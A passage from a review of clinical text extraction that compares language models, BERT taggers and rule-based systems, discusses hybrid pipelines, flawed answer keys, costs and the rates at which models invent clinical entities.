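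Hu and colleagues tested transfer on real hospital records. They trained mainly on notes from UT Physicians in Texas and held back 50 notes from two Boston providers, Partners HealthCare and Beth Israel Deaconess. The gap between BERT and the largest Llama 3 model widened from one point on the Texas notes to seven on the Boston notes, where exact F1 was 0.798 for BERT and 0.872 for Llama. BERT's score fell about twice as much as Llama's. The training set included 25 notes from an intensive care database that also comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the Boston data was not wholly new to either model.

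The size of the advantage depends on where the training and test notes come from. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained BERT and a Llama model on those 25 intensive care notes alone. Llama scored 0.761 and BERT 0.661 on the Texas notes, but they were nearly level on the Boston notes, at 0.793 and 0.783.

The two studies show that language models transfer better than taggers, but neither included a rule-based system for comparison. TiDE provides a partial test because it relies heavily on patterns and was brought to Houston from Stanford. It did poorly on the cancer notes. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which another group had prepared for use with TiDE, it found 97.6% of the identifying details, more than any language model, but the best language model had a higher F1 (0.894 against 0.866). The neurology notes contained mostly standard names and dates and few local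 abbreviations.

Patterns can work quite well across hospitals when the text they match has the same form everywhere. A pattern for "25 mg" should still work at a new hospital where a list of words for skin rashes fails.

### Language models against trained taggers

Taggers such as BERT are harder to beat than rules, because they also recognise words nobody listed. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping BERT where a hospital already has plenty of annotated notes, because it needs much less computing power. On the Boston notes, the largest Llama 3 model took 35.7 seconds a note on two high-end graphics processors, and BERT took 1.6 seconds on one. At those speeds, an archive the size of Culhane's (890,000 notes) would take the Llama model about a year and BERT about 17 days. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which still scored five points higher than BERT on the Boston notes, would take about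 ten weeks.

These language models had all been fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, small ones can do very badly. *Domain-specific versus general large language models* (Elvas and Carvalho, 2026) compared MediAlbertina, a tagger trained on Portuguese hospital records, with four Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters that were given only a prompt and two examples. The test set was 20 reports from a Lisbon hospital, in which an oncology specialist had marked 149 entities. MediAlbertina had an F1 of 0.430, and the Llama models had F1 scores between 0.096 and 0.123. On a laptop without a graphics card, MediAlbertina finished in 79 seconds, while the Llama models took between half an hour and two hours.

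In Elvas and Carvalho's study, the Llama models found fewer than one in ten of the entities, and eight or nine out of ten items they returned were wrong, so the paper's description of them as conservative hardly fits. The set-up may explain part of this, because the software discarded any answer it could not parse and any entity whose character positions fell outside the note, and language models are bad at counting characters. The models also date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models a hospital would choose now.

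Larger models have done much better when given only a prompt, and they have improved fast. Elvas and Carvalho's review of 47 earlier studies includes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within a few months of each other. On sample medical transcripts, relaxed F1 rose from 0.634 with GPT-3.5 to 0.804 with GPT-4, and on reports of vaccine reactions it rose from 0.301 to 0.593. With more careful prompts, GPT-4 scored 0.861 and 0.736. A BERT tagger trained for the task scored 0.901 and 0.802.

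Shimizu and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o with one annotated example. It scored 53.4 on case reports and 49.9 on progress notes. The drop was small, as expected for a model that hadn't been trained on either, but GPT-4o still trailed BERT by ten points on the unfamiliar progress notes.

The de-identification study is the best evidence for prompting a recent model. OpenMed, a tagger trained to find personal details, caught 80.1% of them in the Houston cancer notes with a precision of 69.4%. Sonnet did much better on both measures, but OpenMed hadn't been trained on that hospital's notes. The study therefore supports prompting when a hospital has no annotated notes of its own, but doesn't show whether prompting is still better when it does.

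Fine-tuning a language model has become cheap, but annotating the notes to train it on is expensive. Elvas and Carvalho's review describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was trained in 24 hours on one consumer graphics card and outperformed BERT-type taggers on biomedical texts. In the Japanese primary care study, Google's Gemma 2 27B needed 500 annotated notes to reach an F1 of 0.906. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, reached 0.875 with a few examples in the prompt, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A hospital can perhaps skip annotation if it is allowed to send its notes to a commercial service. Otherwise, it will have to pay for annotation, and could then train a tagger on the same notes.

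### When the answer key is wrong

Each of these scores depends on a reference, the set of answers that people have marked as correct. If the annotator of the invented discharge line overlooks the penicillin allergy, the reference has four entries instead of five. A language model that correctly returns all five then gets a precision of 4/5, or 0.80, because the allergy counts as a false positive, just as a made-up aspirin entry would. A program that also overlooks the allergy but returns the other four gets a perfect score.

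The distortion grows as models get better. Suppose a share p of a system's output is truly correct, and the annotators missed a share m of the true items at random. The measured precision is then

p × (1 − m)

With p = 0.98 and m = 0.075, that comes to about 0.91. The system appears to get 9% of its items wrong but actually gets 2% wrong, so nearly four in five of its apparent errors are the annotators' omissions. For a weak system with p = 0.60, the same omissions account for only one apparent error in ten.

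In Houston, the language models removed 414 details that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted them as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them, covering 22 terms such as hospital abbreviations and operating-room codes, and judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers. The annotators had missed them despite being trained to look for this kind of identifier.

Palacios and colleagues then marked the 22 terms throughout the ten notes with the most disagreement, which raised the number of identifying details in the reference from 1,531 to 1,758. On those notes, the basic prompt's recall fell from 0.972 to 0.847. The prompt that named local terms and listed things to leave alone had a recall of 0.981. Of the three prompts tested, the basic one had the highest F1 against the old reference and the lowest against the corrected one.

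The correction favors the models because the team picked the notes where models and annotators differed most, all the added terms came from model output, and nobody reviewed the other 365 details. Anything that both the annotators and the models overlooked is still missing from the reference.

Data that staff enter during routine care also contains errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used German notes on 100 men who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer in Tübingen. Llama 3.1 8B filled in up to 61 fields per patient from these notes, and study nurses and physicians had already filled in the same fields. For the last ten patients, a medical physicist first checked the hand-entered values, and about 7.5% needed correcting.

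For 24 of the first 90 patients, the form had no date for the ECOG score, a rating of how far illness limits daily life, but the model supplied one. For 23 of these apparent inventions, the score was in the notes but staff had not entered its date. The team's own check found that only 14 of those 23 dates were right. Four of the nine wrong dates were about a month out.

The model was still less accurate than the staff. It matched 83.8% of the corrected values for the ten test patients, whereas about 92.5% of the hand-entered values had needed no correction. Ten patients is a small sample. The model is also small and old, but a Llama 3.1 model nearly nine times as large did no better, at 80%.

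Other reviews have found that many apparent errors were not the model's. In *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, reviewers attributed only 38 of 134 apparent false positives to the model, and two of those 38 were fabrications. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) reports that a model's output on stroke procedure notes was closer to the experts' reading than non-expert annotators' labels were.

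Experts also make mistakes. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, two annotators disagreed on 165 of 1,700 labels. One of them, a senior neurologist, settled the disagreements and sided with the other annotator 72 times. At least 4% of the neurologist's first labels were therefore wrong by their own later judgement.

### What an overall score hides

Even with a better reference, an overall score can hide the errors that matter. Dates made up 72.1% of the identifying details in the Houston notes, so a system that is good at dates gets a high total almost regardless of how it does on the rest. Sonnet's overall recall was 96.0% with the basic prompt, but in the category that includes pager codes and similar identifiers, the best language models caught only 50–78%, and TiDE caught 15.7%.

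Precision can be as low as it was for the smallest model in Calgary, and changing the prompt alone can make a large difference. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a precision of 0.198 with the basic prompt and 0.924 with the revised one.

Some categories of clinical entities are rare but important. If allergies make up 2% of the entities in a set of notes, a model could miss every allergy and still have an overall recall of 0.98.

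## The case for combining rules and a language model

In the Polish hospital study, the dictionary missed unlisted words, while the language models dropped months from ages. Tworek and colleagues describe a combination of the two methods as the ideal. A hybrid pipeline combines a language model with one or more deterministic components, which always give the same output for the same input. It should make fewer errors than either method alone if each method handles the tasks it does well.

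### Two ways to divide the work

In rules-first routing, the program applies its rules to every item and calls the language model only where they fail. Suppose a discharge line reads "metoprolol 25 mg PO BID, halve if dizzy". A pattern matches the dose, route and frequency but not "halve if dizzy", so the program sends the sentence to the model with a list of permitted answers and puts the reply into the record. If the line had ended at "BID", the program would have accepted the pattern's result without calling the model. With this approach, most of the record remains traceable to a rule.

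In the other arrangement, the model reads everything and code handles the steps that follow fixed rules. The model returns "metoprolol", "25 mg" and "BID". Code converts BID to two doses a day, multiplies to get 50 mg a day, and looks up metoprolol's identifier in a drug vocabulary. Every entry now depends on the model's reading, but the model never does arithmetic or writes an identifier from memory. If the daily dose is wrong, a programmer can compare the three strings with the note to see whether the reading or the calculation failed.

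### Rules first on lung-scan reports

*Who labels best*, published in May 2026 by radiologists at Heidelberg University Hospital, is the most detailed test of rules-first routing. It used 2,923 reports, one per patient, of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The 138 doctors who wrote the reports worked in a network of 14 hospitals and all used the same template. Its 14 fields include whether there is a clot, where it is, how much of the arteries it blocks and whether the right side of the heart is under strain. The template offers fixed choices, but doctors can then edit its text in an ordinary word processor, and those edits make the extraction rules fail.

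The rule-based program looks in each field for an exact match with one permitted value. If it finds one, and the value doesn't contradict the rest of the report, the field is valid. If the report gives no information for the field, the field is missing. Otherwise, the field is invalid. For example, the template records the size of the right ventricle relative to the left as below 1, or as 1 or above. If a doctor changed that line to "about 1", the field would be invalid. A clot location would also be invalid if the rest of the report ruled out a clot.

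Of the 40,922 fields, 40,007 were valid, 146 were missing and 769 were invalid. The invalid fields came from 420 reports, or 14.4% of the total. The program called a language model only for these reports, which took 85.6% fewer calls than sending every report. The prompt defined the fields and listed the permitted answers, and a schema fixed the field names and data types. The program then inserted the model's answers and left the valid fields unchanged. The team did not send missing fields to the model and excluded them from the scoring.

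The team ran this pipeline with 22 models (18 open-weight models and four versions of GPT-4) and also had each model fill in all the fields by itself. Eight radiologists divided the same reports among themselves and chose values from drop-down menus.

To make the answer key, two senior radiologists read the 769 invalid fields without seeing any model output. They agreed on 763 before discussing them. They assigned a value to 647 and left 122 as invalid because they could not determine the answer from the text. For the valid fields, the key used the values the rules had extracted.

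*How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) measured time and cost on the same reports and counted how often all 14 fields were right.

| | F1 | Reports with every field right | Time for all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 91.3% | under 1 second |
| Radiologists | 0.92 | 95.0% | 32.8 hours |
| Language models alone | 0.95 | 85.1% | 6.7 hours |
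| Hybrid | 0.99 | 98.5% | 1.0 hour |

For the two rows with language models, F1 and time are medians over the 22 models, and the middle column is a mean. The mean includes some very small models, such as Qwen3 0.6B, which got every field right in only 54.3% of reports, compared with 96.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. A hospital would choose one of the better models, so it is fairer to compare the hybrid's 0.99 with the 0.98 that GPT-4.1-mini and the open-weight Falcon3 10B reached alone.

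The rules got 98.5% of individual fields right, although their F1 was only 0.81. The F1 is probably an average over the possible values of each field, so mistakes on rare values have a large effect on it.

The choice of model mattered much less in the hybrid than when models were used alone, because the hybrid used a model for fewer than 2% of fields. Half of the hybrid's F1 scores lay between 0.98 and 0.99, while half of the scores for models alone lay between 0.91 and 0.97. On the 647 invalid fields that had an answer, the typical open-weight model got 88.1% right and the typical GPT-4 version 91.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

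### An answer key that came from the rules

The hybrid copies the rules' output on valid fields, and the answer key for those fields was that same output. The scoring therefore could not mark the hybrid wrong on 40,007 of the 40,776 scored fields. A radiologist or a model working alone was marked wrong for a correct reading wherever the rules had misread the report.

The effect on the result is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of fields the rules accept, e the share of those they get wrong, and s the share of the remaining fields that the model gets right. The hybrid's error rate is

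a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

Here a is 0.981 and s is about 0.88. The answer key in effect sets e to zero, which leaves an error rate of 0.019 × 0.12, or about 0.2%, matching the reported accuracy of 99.8%. The best models got about 0.5% of fields wrong on their own. The hybrid's lead over them would disappear if the rules had silently misread just under 0.3% of the fields they accepted, or roughly 110 of the 40,007. Fewer misreadings would be enough if the models had read those fields correctly, because the key would have counted some of their right answers as errors.

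To check for silent errors, the team randomly sampled 400 accepted fields, no more than one from each report, and compared them with the radiologists' own labels. The two agreed in 399 cases, and in the other the radiologist was wrong. With no errors found in 400 fields, the true error rate is probably below about 3/400, or 0.75%. If the true rate were 0.3%, an audit of this size would still find no errors about 30% of the time. The sample also excluded the 420 reports with at least one field that broke the rules, where a valid-looking value is probably most likely to be wrong.

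Other evidence suggests that silent errors were rare. The radiologists' labels differed from the key on only about 0.5% of fields, including the radiologists' own mistakes. Exact matching against a short list of permitted values also leaves little room for misreading. The hybrid's lead over the best models is therefore probably real, but it is small and the audit could not confirm it. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that unnoticed rule errors could have favoured the hybrid.

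The errors that the scoring did catch were mostly in the 122 fields that the senior radiologists had left as invalid. The text for these fields was ambiguous or contradictory, but the model chose a permitted value anyway, as if it had turned "about 1" into "1 or above", which is a hallucination in the broad sense. The other errors mainly involved uncertain clot locations and hedged or approximate descriptions of the amount of clot, the ventricle ratio and the blood supply to the lung.

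These 122 fields, which had no right answer, are only 0.3% of the total but 16% of those the model received, because rules-first routing removes the easy cases. A pipeline built this way needs an "unclear" option and somebody to read the cases marked unclear.

### How far rules-first routing carries to free text

The Heidelberg program can route a field to the model because it can detect when a rule has failed. Each field has its own place in the template and a short list of permitted values, so the program can recognize anything else there as an error. This check would not work on free text, which has no fixed place for each field.

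In the invented discharge line, a dictionary would find "MI" in "Father had MI at 52". If the rule for family members failed, as ConText's sometimes did, the program would record a heart attack for the patient. It would accept the entry because every value is permitted, so the sentence would never go to the model, which would probably have attributed the heart attack to the father. A misspelled drug name would produce no entry at all. This would count as a missing field under Heidelberg's approach, which does not send missing fields to the model. Only 146 fields were missing there, but in free text most possible entities are absent from any given note, and the program cannot distinguish an absent drug from a misspelled one.

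The Heidelberg team similarly recommends compact rules for rigid templates and a language model as the main tool for mostly free-text reports, and places its own reports between the two. The Japanese primary care results in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* are consistent with this recommendation, even though physicians had reviewed 622 training notes to write the regular expressions.

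A stricter test of whether the rules have failed can extend the method a little way into free text. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) turned 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public hospital database, into tables. For the section on the patient's condition at discharge, their program deletes every phrase the rules recognise and sends the whole section to the model if any text is left. For simpler sections, it accepts only single-line entries that match a list of terms or a restricted set of characters. The share of sections that the rules handled without the model ranged from 99.1% for allergies to 20.0% for procedures.

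The team sent medication lists, past history, examination findings and test results directly to the model. They left the account of the hospital stay, the section the invented line comes from, as plain text because they found no reliable way to split it into fields.

Schwethelm and colleagues had three doctors check the model's output against the notes but excluded the rules' output, reasoning that rules are deterministic and easy to audit. But a deterministic rule that misreads a phrase misreads it every time, so the review could not measure the errors that go unnoticed when the rules run first.

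*PHENO-RAG* (Celsa, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order for Italian reports on patients with liver cancer. The model tries every item first, and regular expressions run only where it returns "not reported", so the rules no longer have to detect their own failures. Two physicians labelled 100 reports by hand, so the reference labels did not come from the rules. The best combination, with OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, had a median F1 of 0.92 on six yes-or-no items such as whether the cancer had spread into blood vessels. With this order, however, no rule checks a finding that the model invents. The scoring also counted "not reported" as an error, so a wrong guess by a backup rule could do little to lower the score.

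### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Dates are a good candidate for the other arrangement, in which a model reads the text and code does the calculation. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) describes a four-step pipeline for instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks", which a scheduling system needs as a test and a date.

1. A tagger built on BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical articles, marks the actions and the time phrases in the note.
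2. A small trained component scores each action against each time phrase, and against the option that the note gives no time, and keeps the best match.
3. A list of synonyms turns each action into a standard name, so that "computed tomography" becomes "CT Scan".
4. Fixed rules turn the time phrase into a number of days after the visit. A week counts as 7 days, a month as 30 and a year as 365.

The part that reads the note is thus a tagger, not a large language model, though the division of labour is the same. The team compared the pipeline with two language models that wrote the action and the date directly. GPT-4o-mini was prompted, and Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on the same training notes as the tagger. One test set had 259 notes with kinds of action that occurred in training, and another had 259 notes with six kinds that did not.

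The language models nearly always named the right action, with F1 between 0.93 and 0.99. When the action and the exact day both had to be right, their F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, while the pipeline scored 0.997 on familiar actions and 0.986 on new ones. Some of the models' dates were far off. For "ten mos", Llama gave a date 182 days ahead instead of 300. For "in approximately two months", GPT-4o-mini gave a date 304 days in the past.

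The benchmark was very controlled in ways that helped the pipeline. All 2,000 notes were synthetic. For each one, a program picked the actions and the number of days, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote a note around them. The answer key also treats a month as 30 days, as the pipeline's last step does, while the language models had to return calendar dates. For a visit on 10 January 2026 with the instruction "in two months", the key's answer is 60 days later, 11 March. A model that answered 10 March, as most receptionists would, would score nothing unless its prompt had told it to count 30-day months.

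Some of the models' apparent failures were therefore probably correct dates, but this can't explain all of them. On familiar actions, Llama's dates were off by 21 days on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 24, whereas the 30-day convention shifts a date within the coming year by about five days at most. These averages could come from a few huge mistakes, though, so they don't show how many of the wrong dates were off by only a day or two.

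Laufer and colleagues also found 48 follow-up items in 20 real transcribed notes, but only 19 fitted the pipeline's list of 28 actions. A quarter were changes to medication, and others were specialist appointments with no stated procedure. The near-perfect scores apply to the kinds of instruction the generator could produce, which were a minority of what doctors wrote.

The team concedes that a language model with access to a calculator would close most of the gap. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B both date from 2024, and current models are much better at this kind of arithmetic. The pipeline would still make it easier to trace a wrong date to the tagger, the link or the date rule.

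In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a system for lung cancer staging in which a language model extracts the extent of the tumour, the lymph nodes involved and any distant spread, and code works out the stage from these findings. On 1,000 cases in English, the system using Qwen2.5 7B got the stage exactly right in 26.9% of cases, compared with 8.1% when the model worked out the stage itself. The remaining errors presumably occurred because the model had extracted the wrong findings.

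The form of the model's output also affects the result. Lu and colleagues used a further set of rules to pick the section of a treatment guideline that applies to a patient. The rules' choice matched the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases when the model filled in fixed fields and code computed the stage, but in 24.7% when the model wrote a free-text summary and estimated the stage itself. The study tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the drop would probably be smaller with a larger model.

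A program can handle terminology codes in the same way. In the pipeline for *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, the language model suggests a diagnosis code, which the program treats only as a candidate to look up in the official US table. The program discards any identifiers the model proposes for SNOMED CT, a large international clinical vocabulary.

### Costs and upkeep

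Rules-first routing saves money roughly in proportion to the number of reports it keeps from the model. At Heidelberg, 14.4% of the reports went to a model, and the median cost fell to 14% of the original, from €1.19 to €0.17. That saved about €1 on all 2,923 reports, or some €350 per million. With the most expensive model, the cost fell from €21.10 to €3.10, a saving of about €6,200 per million. Fink and colleagues did not count the work of writing, testing and updating the rules, which would surely have cost more than the rules saved on these reports.

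Their figures also suggest that a pipeline without a language model could be cheaper. Radiologists took about 40 seconds per report, so one could have worked through all 420 reports with invalid fields in under five hours, at a labour cost of about €180.

Rules save less money as the text becomes less structured. The model bill for *MIMIC-Note-Extract* was €1,895, and the team estimates that sending everything to the model would have cost €2,216, so rules saved 14.5%. Rules saved €124 of the €125 estimated for allergies, but allergies made up less than 6% of the €2,216. The five sections that always went to the model made up 78%. Text that rules can handle tends to be short, so it is also cheap to process with a model.

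Routing matters more when hardware is limited. Shi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Clinical NLP at Scale with a Hybrid Framework*, searched 2.1 billion notes on US veterans for signs of dementia. Filters on keywords and note titles left 59 million notes. Their BERT model would still have needed more than six months to process them, so they added a small classifier that discarded irrelevant sentences. The whole job took about two weeks.

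The rules in this pipeline only chose which notes the model would process, so a crude keyword did little harm as long as it matched enough of the relevant notes. The pipeline's F1 was 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the BERT model without the rules, but the test set had only 31 patients with dementia, so the difference may be due to chance. The pipeline used no generative model, though the same rules could select notes for one.

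A filter still needs the right keywords, and Shi and colleagues used the model to find missing ones. They ran it on 0.8 million unannotated notes, picked out the relevant sentences that contained none of their keywords, and read them. The final list had 45 keywords, including 11 misspellings found this way. A hospital could repeat this process whenever its notes change, and it would probably have caught the skin-lesion terms missing from the Polish dictionary.

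A hybrid pipeline needs upkeep in two places. If a hospital adds the value "borderline" to a report template, someone has to update both the rules and the model's list of permitted answers. If they forget both, the rules treat every borderline case as invalid and send it to a model that has no correct option to choose. A jump in the share of reports going to the model is a useful warning sign that a template has changed.

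Language models can reduce the work of maintaining rules. Shi and Bucher (2025), in *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System*, call manual rule-writing labour-intensive and propose using a language model only while developing the rules, so that the finished system runs without one. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft their rule code, then tested it, reviewed it by hand and froze it before the evaluation. As drafting a rule takes less work, checking it becomes a larger share of the total effort.

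Maintainers have to decide whether to handle each new exception in the prompt or in code. Schwethelm and colleagues found that each instruction they added to a prompt, however precise, made the model more likely to overthink simple extractions and apply exceptions where they didn't belong. For predictable errors such as malformed dates, they got more reliable results by correcting the output in code.

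## How and how often language models invent clinical entities

Code can repair a malformed date, but it can't easily recognise an invented drug or diagnosis that is plausible, correctly formatted and in the right field, but not supported by the note. In 13,744 judgements of items that a model had extracted from US discharge summaries, three doctors marked 14 as fabricated. Other studies report hallucination rates a hundred times higher, partly because they count other errors too.

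### Why models write things the note does not contain

Unlike a tagger, a language model isn't tied to the words of the note. It copies them only because copying is usually the most probable output. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models to find names in sentences and varied the format of the answer. On two collections of general text, mean F1 was 91.9 out of 100 when the models rewrote the sentence with brackets around each name, but 53.9 when they listed each name with the positions of its first and last characters. When they gave an occurrence number instead of positions, it was 91.2, so the models could find the names but not reliably give their character positions. The position a model reports for "metoprolol" is also generated text, so a program that verifies the entry has to search the note for the word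 itself.

A model can fill gaps in a note with associations from its training. Schwethelm and colleagues describe a past history that reads "R THA / L THA / Stents x2", meaning two hip replacements and two stents. The model recorded "Coronary Artery Stents". The note doesn't say where the stents are, and doctors also put stents in leg arteries, bile ducts and ureters. But "stents" appears so often near "coronary" in medical writing that the model gives "coronary" a high probability. The guess is right for many patients, which makes the errors hard to notice. If a patient's stents were in the leg arteries, the record would wrongly list a heart condition.

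Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, report a similar error by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a synthetic line from a breast cancer report. The line gave the number 8 under "Tumor Site", meaning 8 cm from the nipple, but the model returned "8 o'clock". Doctors do describe the position of breast tumours on a clock face, so the association was sensible, and the line was garbled enough that a person might also have misread it.

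A model can also correct or expand text instead of copying it. A hospital usually wants "HTN" to become "hypertension", and the same ability lets a model repair typing errors. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, a 2026 study of reports on heart arteries, found that language models recognised measurements with typing errors and returned corrected values, while its regular expressions missed them. If a doctor types "0.8 5", a model will probably return 0.85, which is probably what the doctor meant, but that string isn't in the report. Someone checking the entry can't tell a correction from an invention unless the model also returns the original text.

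Sometimes the prompt asks for interpretation. For physical examinations, Schwethelm and colleagues told the model to turn "Rapid breathing" into the medical term tachypnea and to use normal ranges to work out what unlabelled numbers mean. An unlabelled 98 could be an oxygen saturation of 98%, a temperature of 98 °F or a pulse of 98. All three are normal values, so the result would still look normal if the model chose the wrong one.

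A prompt that lists fields to fill also encourages the model to guess. Telling it to leave unknown fields empty helps, but a small model in the Polish study still guessed a child's sex after being told to return "None", and a schema with no empty option forces the model to guess. A related error is returning the nearest match to the requested information, even when the meaning differs. In Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues' 2025 study, *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, a model asked whether a note mentioned "no relief with asthma inhaler" returned "tylenol did not help". Tylenol is a painkiller, so this text would not support the entry even if it was copied exactly from the note.

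### How training can reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace guessing to two stages of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the collection contains none. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and show that

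err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is invalid, and err_iiv is how often the same model would misjudge validity if used as a classifier. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after pretraining. When there are far more invalid statements than valid ones, the model produces invalid statements at least about twice as often as it would misjudge validity. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are the worst case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

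Extraction is easier because the answer is usually in the prompt, so the birthday argument has little bearing on copying "25 mg". It is more relevant to "Stents x2", where the model has to judge whether "coronary" is a valid reading. If it can't judge that reliably, it will sometimes write the wrong one.

The second stage, post-training, is supposed to reduce such errors. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who optimise models for these tests reward guessing.

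Kalai and colleagues did not study extraction, but F1 has a similar effect. Suppose a model returns P items, T of them right, from a note with N true items, so that F1 = 2T / (P + N). If the model adds one item that has a probability p of being right, the expected score becomes

2(T + p) / (P + N + 1)

Adding an entity to a system's output raises its expected F1 whenever the entity's probability of being correct is more than half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 0.90 therefore gains, on average, from adding any entity with a better than 45% chance of being correct. A hospital that chooses its prompt by F1 alone will tend to choose one that includes doubtful entities.

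### Early failures

Some older results reflect problems that have since become smaller. In *An Entity Extraction Pipeline for Medical Text Records Using Large Language Models*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used two Chinese models, with 13 and 14 billion parameters, to answer 68 questions about each of 25,709 pregnancy records from a hospital in Guangxi, China. Their program first picked out the sentences relevant to each question. Accuracy fell when they skipped this step and supplied the whole complaint and history. They attributed the drop to "feature hallucinations", which they considered more frequent in long texts. Current models handle much longer texts, but picking out sentences should still reduce the risk of attributing a relative's disease to the patient.

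Qwen also made many errors when it was given preselected sentences instead of long text. It recorded swelling of both legs in 51.5% of the women, while Baichuan, the other model, recorded it in 4.9%. On 1,500 expert-labelled records, Baichuan was right about 99% of the time on this question and Qwen 52%. Nearly nine in ten of Qwen's positive answers must therefore have been wrong, although its average accuracy over all the questions was 95.5%.

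In *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies*, FLAN-T5 made up snippets and found only 16 of 137 mentions of performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily life. The researchers did not count the made-up snippets. They chose rules instead, which had a precision of only 0.70 and 0.60 for diagnoses on two sets of notes. One false positive was "likely prostate cancer and CLL" (CLL is a type of leukaemia). The words were in the note, but the annotators had not accepted them as a diagnosis.

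### What doctors found in discharge summaries

For *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm and colleagues sent one of two small Gemini models the text that rules could not handle, along with a schema for the answer. Code then checked the output and repeated the request if a check failed.

The doctors compared the model's output with the source text for 171 cases in each of ten sections. Two doctors reviewed 50 of the 171, so an error that both spotted counts twice. Nobody reviewed the patient's sex, the hospital service or the discharge destination, which came from rules alone.

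| Doctors' judgement | Example | Number | Share of 13,744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Insulin missing from the list of home drugs | 231 | 1.7% |
| Wrong attribute | A single dose of furosemide recorded as daily | 157 | 1.1% |
| Altered meaning | The 1,250 mg of calcium carbonate in a 500 mg calcium tablet recorded as the dose | 42 | 0.3% |
| Fabrication | "Coronary" added to "Stents x2" | 14 | 0.1% |
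| Wrong boundaries | A passage cut off two lines early | 10 | 0.1% |
| Ambiguous | "40-80 mg" recorded as a dose of 80 mg | 992 | 7.2% |

Seven of the 14 fabrications were in the lists of discharge drugs. The doctors found none in 3,715 judgements of physical examinations, though the prompt for that section included instructions for some rewording.

The 992 ambiguous items make the fabrication rate less certain. Schwethelm and colleagues excluded them from their accuracy calculation because the source didn't allow a clear decision. All but 53 were in the two drug lists, and many came from one doctor who routinely chose "ambiguous" when the note gave no strength for a drug. Most were probably harmless. But if one in twenty was a fabrication, there would be about 50 more fabrications, and the rate would be nearly 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

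Even a low error rate produces many errors in a large dataset. The table of past medical history has 3.6 million entries. At the rates the doctors found in that section, about 4,000 entries would be fabricated and about 34,000 would have an altered meaning. The estimate for fabricated entries is very rough because it is based on only three fabrications.

Errors also accumulate within a patient's record. Item-level accuracy for past history was 95.2%, but only 72.8% of the histories were right in every item. About one in four histories therefore had at least one error, most often a missing or misclassified item.

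### False positives in breast cancer reports

Hart and Bergamaschi tested seven models on 864 synthetic cases, 419 of which had no correct value to extract. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 21 false positives, or 2.4% of the cases, but this conflicts with the 99.0% accuracy and 99.5% specificity they also report for it. That accuracy allows only about nine errors of all kinds, and that specificity implies about two false positives among the 419 cases.

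A false positive isn't necessarily an invention. In one example, the text under "Glandular Differentiation" was "Tumor is malignant", and the expected answer was a score of 3. The model answered "Cannot be determined", which is a more defensible reading of that text.

The researchers also tested the models on 90 real reports, in which experts had marked 6,651 fields. The experts marked only fields that were present, so the researchers could measure recall, which ranged from 61.8% to 87.7%, but could not count values that a model supplied for absent fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 820 of the marked fields wrong. Some of these errors could be inventions, because a field counted as wrong whether the model left it empty or filled it with an incorrect value.

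### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning teaches a model, through examples, to stay close to the text. *PVminerLLM* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on patients' messages and survey answers. The models had to label topics such as money problems or trust in the clinic and quote the words that supported each label. A quote counted as a hallucination if it did not appear, letter for letter, in the patient's text.

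| Model | Prompt with two examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.16% | 1.32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.03% | 1.31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.58% | 0.88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.87% | 0.73% |

A fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters altered or made up fewer quotes than a prompted model nearly fifty times as large. Some mismatches between the quotes and the message may be corrected spellings, but the prompted models reportedly also produced phrases with no basis in the message.

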